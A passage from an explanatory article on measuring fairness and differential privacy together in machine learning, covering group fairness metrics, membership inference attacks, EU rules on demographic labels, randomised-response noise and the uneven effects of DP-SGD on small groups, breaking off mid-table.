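# Measuring fairness and privacy together in machine learning: why results are hard to compare and what a shared benchmark would need

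## How fairness and privacy are each measured

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases. A fairness test compares how the model treats different groups of people, such as women and men. A privacy test measures how much the model reveals about the people whose records it was trained on.

A bank that uses such a model to decide on loans has reason to run both. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as "high-risk", according to the leasing-industry federation Leaseurope, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules for that class apply from 2 December 2027. In the US, the federal credit regulation stopped recognising liability for neutral-looking practices that fall harder on a protected group on 21 July 2026, according to the consumer-law organisation NCLC. Many state laws still recognise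 such liability. The law firm Steptoe points to Massachusetts, which settled with a student lender in 2025, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

The bank also trained its model on past borrowers' files, so privacy law applies. The EU's data protection board holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous (EDPB, 2024). It wants regulators to decide case by case, and to accept a claim of anonymity only where the likelihood of getting personal data out of the model is insignificant "for any data subject". Measuring the average risk is therefore not enough, because the model could still expose a handful of people.

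### Group fairness

Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay and $Y=0$ for one who would default. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model approves the applicant and $\hat{Y}=0$ when it refuses, and let $G$ be the applicant's group. Group fairness is the requirement that a chosen statistic of the predictions be equal across groups. (The main alternative, individual fairness, asks that similar people get similar treatment. It needs a measure of how similar two people are, and Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, point out that such a measure may be hard to design.)

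Most group measures are a single subtraction. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unfairness in private learning, write it as $M(A)-M(B)$, where $M$ is some performance figure computed within one group. Different choices of $M$ give different measures:

- The accuracy gap compares the share of correct predictions: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=A)-\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=B)$.
- The statistical parity difference compares the share of people approved: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A)-\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$.
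- The equal opportunity difference compares the true positive rate, the share of people who would repay that the model approves: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A)-\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$.

Equalized odds is a stricter condition than equal opportunity. The true positive rates must match, and so must the false positive rates, the share of people who would default that the model approves:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

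Equal opportunity and equalized odds both come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Equalized odds has two parts, so reporting it as a single number means combining them. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger of the two gaps.

A model can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another. Suppose the bank tests its model on 100 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50 people would repay; the model approves 40 of them, along with 10 people who would default. In group B, 20 would repay; the model approves 16 of them, along with 16 who would default.

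| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 |
| Share approved | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 18 points |

By the accuracy gap, equal opportunity and equalized odds, the model is perfectly fair. By statistical parity it is 18 points off. The arithmetic behind this is short. If $p$ is the share of a group that would repay, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then the share approved is $\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$. When both rates are equal across groups, the statistical parity difference comes to

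$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(p_A-p_B)=(0.8-0.2)(0.5-0.2)=0.18.$$

A model that satisfies equalized odds can therefore reach statistical parity only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if it approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The zero accuracy gap also depends on the particular error rates in this example. If the true positive rate rose to 90% in both groups, equalized odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 85% in group A and 82% in group B.

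Hardt and his co-authors argue against statistical parity on two grounds. A bank can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the example, a model that made no mistakes would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, a gap of 30 points. If the bank closed the current model's 18-point gap by approving 18 more people in group B, at least 14 of them would default, because only 4 of the people it rejected there would repay.

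That case is strong, but it depends on taking the recorded outcomes at face value. These measures use only the joint counts of group, outcome and prediction (eight numbers for two groups and yes-or-no outcomes and predictions). Hardt and colleagues prove that no test based only on these counts can distinguish some situations that call for different intuitive notions of fairness. The counts in the table would be the same whether group B's lower repayment rate reflected real differences in income or years of worse loan terms.

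### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a bounded amount. The "output" can be a published statistic or, in machine learning, the trained model itself. Formally, write $P_D(S)$ for the probability that a randomised procedure, run on the dataset $D$, gives an output in the set $S$. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record,

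$$P_D(S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{D'}(S)+\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72. Suppose that if the bank left a past borrower's file out, training would have a 10% chance of producing a model with some particular trait. Leaving $\delta$ aside, including the file can raise that chance to at most about 27%, and because the inequality also holds in the other direction, it can't lower the chance below about 3.7%. Someone who inspects the finished model can learn only a little about whether the file was included. If they started out 50% sure that it was, the model can make them at most about 73% sure.

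The factor grows quickly with $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=\ln 2$, or about 0.69, an output is at most twice as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour (Jiang et al., 2021, *Differential Privacy in Privacy-Preserving Big Data and Learning*). At $\varepsilon=5$, the value that Demelius and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the factor is about 148. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), a budget of zero forbids any use of the data, while an infinite budget allows outputs that would be impossible without a specific person's record. Values in between are harder to interpret, and Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, observe that practitioners have no standard way of choosing one. They propose first deciding what odds of learning something sensitive an adversary may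 have, and then converting those odds into $\varepsilon$.

The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for the bound to fail. Practitioners typically set it below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with $\delta$ equal to that fraction.

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning general facts that apply to a person. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not the smoker took part, so under the definition the study has not leaked the smoker's information. Dwork and Roth also note that differential privacy is "a definition, not an algorithm", so many procedures can meet it for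 the same task, some more accurately than others. For neural networks, the standard procedure is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

An important consequence of the definition for fairness work is that anyone can process a private output further, in any way, without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original data. This follows directly from the definition. If $f$ is the further processing, its result lands in a set $T$ exactly when the private output is in the set of values that $f$ sends to $T$, and the inequality already covers that set.

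### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was in the training data can reveal something new about the person. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where finding out that someone's record was used reveals that the person has the disease. A bank's model trained only on borrowers in arrears would raise the same problem.

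Membership inference attacks work because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident predictions. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target model. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can use its outputs to train a second model that predicts whether a record was in the target's training data. Against a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records, the attack was more than 70% accurate. Against models the team trained on shoppers' purchases using the default settings of commercial services, its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's.

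*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker, who can query the model, computes a score for the record and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss (its error) on the record, where a low loss suggests membership.

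There are several ways to score the attacker. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so blind guessing gets 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds, and chance is again 50%. A third option is to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly labelling only one non-member in a thousand as a member. A "positive" here is a guess of "member" and has nothing to do with loans.

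Carlini and co-authors use two hypothetical attacks to argue for reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but attack B is practically useless and attack A is a serious breach for the users it identifies. The same problem occurs with real models. On an image classifier that the team trained, the simple loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But it was right about only 48% of the 1% of records it was most confident were members, and it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It was good at identifying records that had *not* been in the training set.

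That attack is weak because some records are easy for any model, so a low loss on them is little evidence that the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues replaced it with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which estimates the loss to expect on each record from models that trained on it and from models that did not, then tests which estimate better fits the target model's loss. At low false positive rates, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks. Researchers now usually assess attacks by this kind of worst-case figure, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). Such a figure also fits the European board's test, which concerns "any" person in the data, better than an average over everyone does.

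### A proven bound and a measured attack

Calling a model private may therefore mean either of two different things. A value of $\varepsilon$ is a proven bound on the training procedure. It holds for every dataset and every record, even against attackers with unlimited computing power and any outside information. But $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only for procedures designed for differential privacy, and it does not describe what a particular trained model reveals.

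An attack result measures leakage from one trained model, using one attack and one set of test records. It gives roughly a lower bound on leakage, whereas $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound. Much of the appeal of attacks is that anyone with suitable access can run one, even on a model with no formal protection, but a poor attack makes a leaky model look safe. The EDPB opinion lists differential privacy among the design choices that regulators should check and membership inference among the tests. It adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

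Like the attack result, the group fairness measures describe one trained model on one set of test records, and a second training run can give different values.

### Utility and the three kinds of fairness intervention

Fairness and privacy figures mean little without a measure of utility, which is how well a model does its task, usually given as accuracy or a similar score. A model that refuses every applicant has a statistical parity difference of zero, satisfies equalized odds and leaks nothing about its training data, but it is useless to a bank. Accuracy alone may not identify such a model. In group B of the example, refusing everyone would be right 80 times out of 100, as often as the bank's actual model. Many studies therefore add the AUC, which for a lending model is the chance that it ranks a random person who would repay above a random person who would default.

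*Where to Intervene* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) defines three points at which developers can act when a model has a group gap.

Pre-processing changes the training data. A common method, reweighing, weights each record so that group and outcome become statistically independent. If the bank's training data had the same make-up as the example, each person who would repay would get a weight of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B. With corresponding adjustments for people who would default, both groups would have a weighted repayment rate of 35%.

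In-processing changes how the model is trained. The developer either minimises the model's error while keeping the gap between groups within a limit, or adds a penalty for the gap to the training loss. The size of the penalty sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap.

Post-processing changes a trained model's predictions without changing the model itself, for example by using a different approval threshold for each group. The equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues works this way. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, the method sets four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of group and original prediction.

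All three normally require the developer to know who belongs to which group, which is often sensitive information. AKOS reports that a new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows the use of such data to address bias only where it is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

"Post-processing" has two meanings here, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi distinguish carefully. In differential privacy, it means any further use of a private output, which causes no further privacy loss. In fairness work, it means adjusting predictions, which may cause further loss. To choose its four probabilities, the bank must first estimate how predictions, groups and outcomes are related. If it makes that estimate from the original borrowers' files, it uses the private data a second time, and the first guarantee does not cover that use. If it uses only what a private procedure has already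 released, such as artificial records sampled from a model fitted under differential privacy, the correction causes no further privacy loss.

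## Why the two are usually measured apart

### One model, or every possible dataset

A fairness figure describes one trained model on one set of test records, while the privacy budget describes a training procedure and holds for every possible dataset. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) defines each fairness gap for a particular classifier and a particular distribution of people. If the bank tests the same model on applicants from another region, it may get a different gap, but the privacy budget would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the test set.

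Fairness cannot be inferred from the privacy budget alone. For example, two lending procedures could both ignore the files of past borrowers, with one refusing everybody and the other approving everyone in group A and refusing everyone in group B. Both have $\varepsilon=0$, the strongest guarantee possible, but the statistical parity difference is zero for the first and 100 percentage points for the second. A model can also treat two groups alike and still expose the files it was trained on.

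Engineers also calculate $\varepsilon$ from the settings of the training run, such as the amount of noise and the number of steps, whereas they calculate a fairness gap from predictions on new people and don't need to know how the model was trained. A membership inference attack is closer to a fairness test because both examine one finished model, but they need different records. The attack needs some records that were in the training data and some that were not, while the fairness test needs records with each person's group and true outcome. An auditor who has labelled test records but no list of the training data can run only the fairness test.

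### Separate tools and test data

The software is divided in the same way. AIF360, which began at IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, calculate gaps between groups and offer fairness interventions. Opacus, from Meta, trains neural networks with DP-SGD, and Privacy Meter runs membership inference attacks. A few newer toolkits test both fairness and privacy, but each of these four normally reports figures for only one.

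This division appears even in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers both subjects. It tests AI agents that do machine-learning research, giving each agent existing code and up to 100 steps to improve a score. Of its eight tasks, one concerns privacy and another concerns fairness.

| | Privacy task | Fairness task |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10: small photographs in ten classes | COMPAS: records used to predict reoffending |
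| Tool | Privacy Meter | AIF360 |
| Score | AUC of a membership inference attack | Absolute average odds difference |
| Target | 0.5 | 0 |
| Starting model | 0.811 | 0.379 |
| Score ranked best | 0.175 | 0.039 |

(The average odds difference is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.)

FML-bench doesn't score any model on both fairness and privacy. Its privacy task uses CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, so fairness between groups of people can't be measured there. The COMPAS records in its fairness task include race and sex, and the benchmark could also run a membership inference attack on a COMPAS model, since such attacks already work on tables such as hospital records, but it doesn't. One agent cut the average odds difference from 0.379 to 0.039, and nobody measured whether its changes made the model leak more about its training data.

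The privacy scores also contain a mistake that a specialist would probably have caught. FML-bench keeps each agent's lowest AUC, although the stated target is 0.5. The lowest result, 0.175, means that the attack mostly ranked members below non-members. An attacker who reversed the ranking would get an AUC of 0.825, slightly better than the 0.811 achieved against the undefended model. The other four agent runs ended between 0.481 and 0.491, which is much closer to real protection. The benchmark still counts 0.175 as one of the top-ranked agent's four first places. Its instructions to agents also include a target true positive rate near zero at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend, but the ranking uses only the AUC.

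Fairness researchers have their own datasets, mostly small tables about people. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh use six, covering census incomes, law students, criminal defendants, bank customers, school pupils and German borrowers. These tables suit a joint test better than CIFAR-10 because researchers can both run privacy attacks on them and compare results across demographic groups.

### Restrictions on group labels

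The bank's own data may lack group labels. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies (*EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act*). These categories are race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone (notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*). They do not include sex or age, so the bank can compare women with men under the ordinary rules for personal data, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

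The AI Act had such an exception in Article 10(5), for providers (the developers) of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, widened it. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The exception still covers providers of high-risk systems, and it now also covers deployers of those systems (the organisations that use them) and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For those newly covered, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

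The test of necessity did not become easier. The European Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with plain necessity, but the lawmakers put the stricter wording back, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The recitals describe the safeguards as the same ones that applied under Article 10(5). An organisation that uses the exception must meet six conditions:

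- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access.
- It gives no other party access to the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

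These conditions allow a bank to test its own model, but they make a shared test difficult. On its face, the ban on access by other parties stops the bank from passing its labelled records to outside researchers, who then can't repeat the test or run a privacy attack on the same people. Because of the deletion rule, a later test of a retrained model may need fresh labels. Article 4a also creates no duty to test for the newly covered organisations.

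The GDPR may still change. A separate proposal on data and privacy law was still going through the EU's legislative process in early July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Similarly, US credit card companies could not ask applicants about their race but had to prove that their decisions did not discriminate, as Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro observed in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020). The federal duty has since narrowed, as described earlier.

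Even where a company is allowed to ask for demographic data, few people may provide it. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members, and because they volunteered it, they may not represent the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests its ranking systems with this limited data. It randomly changes some of the volunteers' answers and combines the answers with probabilities of race or ethnicity estimated from members' surnames and locations. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the ranking results. The teams exchange only encrypted data and decrypt only group-level results.

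LinkedIn's tests of two systems found no statistically significant disparity, but the company left out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. In one of the tests, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the system's ranking quality on its full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the exclusions are the most likely cause. The comparison between groups can still be valid for the members who remained, but it may not hold for the whole country.

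### How noisy labels shrink a gap

LinkedIn changes answers using a method called randomised response. With two groups, each person reports their true group with probability $1-p$ and the other group with probability $p$, so nothing about a person can be proved from their report alone. The method satisfies local differential privacy with $\varepsilon=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, where "local" means that noise is added before anyone collects the data. At $\varepsilon=1$, $p$ is about 0.269.

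Adding noise to group labels for privacy mixes the groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to a minority. At $\varepsilon=1$, about 73 of them report their true group, but about 242 of the 900 majority applicants also report "minority". Fewer than a quarter of the 315 people with that label belong to the minority, so a comparison by label is between two groups that both consist mostly of majority applicants.

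In general, if a share $\pi$ of the people belongs to the minority,

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}\times\left[\frac{\pi(1-p)}{\pi(1-p)+(1-\pi)p}-\frac{\pi p}{\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p)}\right].$$

The first fraction is the share of true minority members among people labelled "minority", and the second is their share among people labelled "majority". If labels were perfect, these would be 1 and 0, and the measured gap would equal the true gap. The table shows the gap a tester would measure on average when the true gap is 10 points.

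| Privacy budget | Groups of equal size | 10% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| $\varepsilon=2$ | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| $\varepsilon=4.5$ | 9.8 | 9.1 | 4.8 |

The bottom row uses LinkedIn's budget of $\varepsilon=4.5$. With LinkedIn's six categories, this changes 5.26% of answers, so it distorts results little except for very small groups. At $\varepsilon=1$, by contrast, a regulator who accepted any measured gap under 5 points would pass a lender whose true gap was 10. Osoba and colleagues concede that 4.5 is somewhat high for a privacy guarantee used on its own, and they rely on encryption and deletion for much of the protection.

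The same noise can also distort different fairness measures by different amounts, because $\pi$ depends on the measure. For statistical parity, $\pi$ is the minority's share of all applicants, while for equal opportunity it is the minority's share of the people who would repay. In the bank example from the previous section, each group had 100 people, but group B had only 20 of the 70 repayers. At $\varepsilon=1$, a 10-point gap in approval rates would appear as 4.6 points, and a 10-point gap in true positive rates as 3.9.

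All of this assumes that the flips are independent of the prediction once the true group is known (and, for error rates, the true outcome). Randomised response guarantees this if the model has no access to the reported label. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a model is exactly fair on the reported labels if and only if it is exactly fair on the true ones. Small nonzero measured gaps are less reassuring because they understate the true gaps.

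The formula no longer holds if the model uses the reported label. Suppose the bank approved everyone labelled "A" and refused everyone labelled "B". At $\varepsilon=1$, the measured gap would be 100 points, but the true gap would be only 46, because about 27% of each group has the wrong label. The measured gap can also be too small. Mozannar and his co-authors construct a model that satisfies equalized odds on the reported labels but violates it on the true ones.

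False answers also break the assumption. According to *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022), people from stigmatised groups are more likely to lie when they have no privacy protection. Nobody knows how often they do, or whether the rate varies with how the model treats people. Randomised response reduces the incentive to lie, because anyone can say that the mechanism picked their answer. The noise it adds has a known rate, so it may harm a fairness test less than the false answers it prevents.

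The shrinking may also reflect a real gain in fairness. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that randomised response never widens the gap in outcomes between the labelled groups in a dataset, and they use noisy labels to train fairer models. They test on the original labels to check whether the models became fairer. A study that used noisy labels for testing too would find smaller gaps even if the model had not changed.

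### Correcting the gap

Since the bank knows $p$, it can undo the shrinkage. If a share $q$ of people report "minority", the true minority share is $\pi=(q-p)/(1-2p)$. The bank substitutes $\pi$ into the bracket above and divides the measured gap by the result. With more than two groups, Mozannar and colleagues write the rates for the reported groups as a matrix times the rates for the true groups, estimate the matrix from the reported data, and invert it.

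Developers can also build the correction into training. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) shows that they can keep an existing fairness method and tighten the limit on the gap from $\tau$ to $\tau(1-\alpha-\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the noise in the groups. For equal groups at $\varepsilon=1$, a developer who wanted a true gap of at most 5 points would set the limit at about 2.3 points. When the noise rates are unknown, existing methods can estimate them from the noisy data.

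The price of the correction is variance. Dividing a measured gap by 0.19 restores its average size, but it also makes every chance fluctuation about five times as large. If outcomes vary about equally within both groups, the number of people needed for a given precision rises by a factor of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\pi(1-\pi)(1-2p)^2}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, this is about 4.7 for equal groups, 11 for a 10% minority and 94 for a 1% minority. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 applicants, 10% of them from a minority, and approves about half. The 95% margin of error on the approval gap is about 3.3 points with true labels and about 11 points with corrected labels, so with corrected labels the bank could not reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from none.

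Mozannar and colleagues reach the same conclusion for equalized odds by proving a general bound on the error. The bound falls with the square root of the number of people and grows with the inverse square of the share of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. But it is too loose for planning a test. For 10,000 people, two groups, $\varepsilon=1$ and a smallest combination of 5%, it far exceeds 100 points at 95% confidence.

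Juarez and Korolova are more optimistic because they consider much larger populations. They study models that run on people's phones, such as speech recognisers. Each phone measures how well the model works for its owner and adds noise to both the result and the owner's group before sending them. With 100,000 phones, a privacy budget of 1.86 is enough to keep the error in the measured gap below 10 points with 99% probability. Getting the error below one point on the same budget takes 10 million phones. These requirements are conservative, and Apple reported half a billion active Siri users in 2018. Juarez and Korolova conclude that privacy need not conflict with finding disparities. That is reasonable for a company of Apple's size, but few lenders have 10 million borrowers. Even in the phone setting, the error grows rapidly for groups below 1% of users.

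### Guessing the groups instead

A tester who can't collect labels can estimate them. LinkedIn uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines US census tables on surnames and places to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. The tester then counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member when calculating that group's average.

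Errors in these guesses are harder to correct than the noise added by randomised response, because they may be related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyses the case where testers guess the group from location. The estimate overstates the overall disparity if people in the disadvantaged group are more likely to get loans than their neighbours from the advantaged group, and understates it if they are less likely. The bias disappears as the data grow only if the outcome is independent of the group within each location, which testers can't check without the missing group labels.

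One response is to report a range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses two different estimators to derive an upper and a lower bound on the true gap, which hold under certain conditions on how the true group, the guessed group and the model's predictions are related. A small sample of true group labels can also help. LinkedIn used its volunteers' answers to compare versions of BISG, and found that dropping location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. But the volunteers chose to respond, so estimates that are good for them may not be good for everyone else.

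### Adding noise to the result

Adding noise to every label causes much of the loss in precision. If the bank is allowed to hold the true labels, it can calculate the result first and add noise only to what it publishes. In the test of 10,000 applicants, it could count approvals and refusals in each group and add noise to the four counts. At $\varepsilon=1$, this would typically move the approval gap by a few tenths of a point at most, far less than the sampling error. But the applicants would have to trust the bank with their true answers, and the bank would need a legal basis for holding them.

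Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, take this approach to measuring unfairness in a database, before anyone trains a model on it. They state each fairness criterion as an independence condition, for example that income should not depend on sex, or should not depend on sex among people who work the same hours. They then offer three scores for how far the data depart from the condition:

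- The first measures how strongly the two attributes depend on each other. The usual measure of dependence, mutual information, can change too much when one record changes, so they replace it with a distance between probability distributions that needs less noise.
- The second approximates the smallest number of records that someone would have to add or remove to make the condition true.
- The third adds up the contributions of the records that do most to violate the condition.

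Vologdin and colleagues calculated the three scores on 10,000 records from the Adult census dataset, averaging ten runs at $\varepsilon=1$. They used four criteria, concerning education, sex, race, and sex given working hours. All three scores showed a similar pattern across the criteria. The pattern matched the fairness gaps of two models that the team trained privately on the same data with a privacy budget of 10.

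A developer could therefore use the scores as a warning about a dataset that no outsider may inspect. The scores can't replace a test of the finished model, because inferring that a model will be unfair from unfair data assumes that the recorded outcomes resemble what a reasonable classifier would predict. They also aren't percentage-point gaps that a regulator could compare with a limit. The privacy budget of 1 covers only the publication of the scores. If the bank trains a model on the same records, it uses a further budget for the same people, and a full account of their privacy has to include both.

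## How private training changes results for different groups

A bank can make its lending model private by training it with DP-SGD, but this usually lowers the model's accuracy. Compared with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same data, the private model may lose more performance for one group than for another. Researchers call this the disparate impact of private training. Measuring it requires comparing two models, whereas each fairness gap described earlier is measured on a single model. Private training can therefore have a disparate impact and still narrow a fairness gap, if the group that started ahead loses more.

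### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network learns in many small steps. For each record, the training software computes a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise its error on that record fastest. It then moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient's length, called its norm, tends to be large when the model is badly wrong about the record.

One step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

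1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each.
2. Clip the gradients: shorten any whose norm exceeds a limit $C$ until its norm is exactly $C$, and leave the others alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation $\sigma C$ for every parameter.
5. Divide by the batch size $B$ and move the parameters against the result, by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$.

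In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one borrower changes the sum by at most $C$, so noise proportional to $C$ can hide that borrower. Without clipping, a single gradient could be any size, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough. Engineers then add up the privacy loss from all the steps to get $\varepsilon$.

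The procedure can affect groups differently even though it doesn't use group membership. Suppose a batch contains 90 majority borrowers with gradients of norm 0.5 and 10 minority borrowers with gradients of norm 4, and the clipping threshold is $C=1$. Before clipping, the norms add up to 45 for the majority and 40 for the minority, so the minority contributes 47% of the total. Clipping leaves the majority's gradients unchanged and scales each minority gradient down to norm 1, so the minority's total falls to 10 and its share to 18%.

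The noise is the same for both groups, but it is larger relative to the minority's influence on the model. With $\sigma=1$, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 1. The majority can push the model by up to 45 in its preferred direction, and the minority can push it by up to 10 in its own.

### What the first experiments found

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first reported the effect. They compared private and ordinary neural networks on several tasks, most of them with a deliberately or naturally small group:

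- To recognise gender from faces, they trained on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training cost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces.
- To classify tweets as positive or negative, they used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At budgets of 3.87 and 8.99, the private models learned the Standard American tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy than the ordinary model on the others.
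- To classify animals in photographs, they used eight classes, from 20,574 images of birds down to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At $\varepsilon=4.67$, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception: the class was fairly small, but both models did well on it.
- To predict the next word in Reddit posts, they trained on 80,000 users. The private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with tiny vocabularies, because it mostly predicted very common words.

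A further test, on age classification, used faces divided into 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. Private training reduced accuracy most for the combinations on which the non-private model was least accurate.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The 5,000 test images for the gender task had the same skin-tone split as the training data, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces. If accuracy on them was around 80%, the 95% margin of error was about 9 points. In the tweet task, the team had added an emoji linked to sentiment and dialect to nine in ten tweets to make them easier to learn. The tests are more convincing together than individually because the same pattern appeared in such different tasks.

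Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then looked for the cause with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 examples of most other digits. The ordinary model got 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s right. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=6.23$, accuracy fell to 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s.

Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone. If the two losses had simply added up, the private model would have reached 89%. It scored lower because each operation makes the other more harmful. Unclipped gradients from the 8s were large enough to outweigh the noise, and clipped gradients could still build up over many steps when there was no noise. Under DP-SGD, a batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s, which together could push the model by at most 2 or 3, compared with about 28 for the 2s. The noise was 0.8 in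 every direction.

### Gradient size and group size

The natural conclusion was that private training harms small groups. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment and added two sets of census records, with contrary results. (Accuracy and loss are in percentage points.)

| Data | Group | Training records | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy | Loss |
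|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, few 8s | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 7.1 |
| | Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9 | 24.9 | 68.1 |
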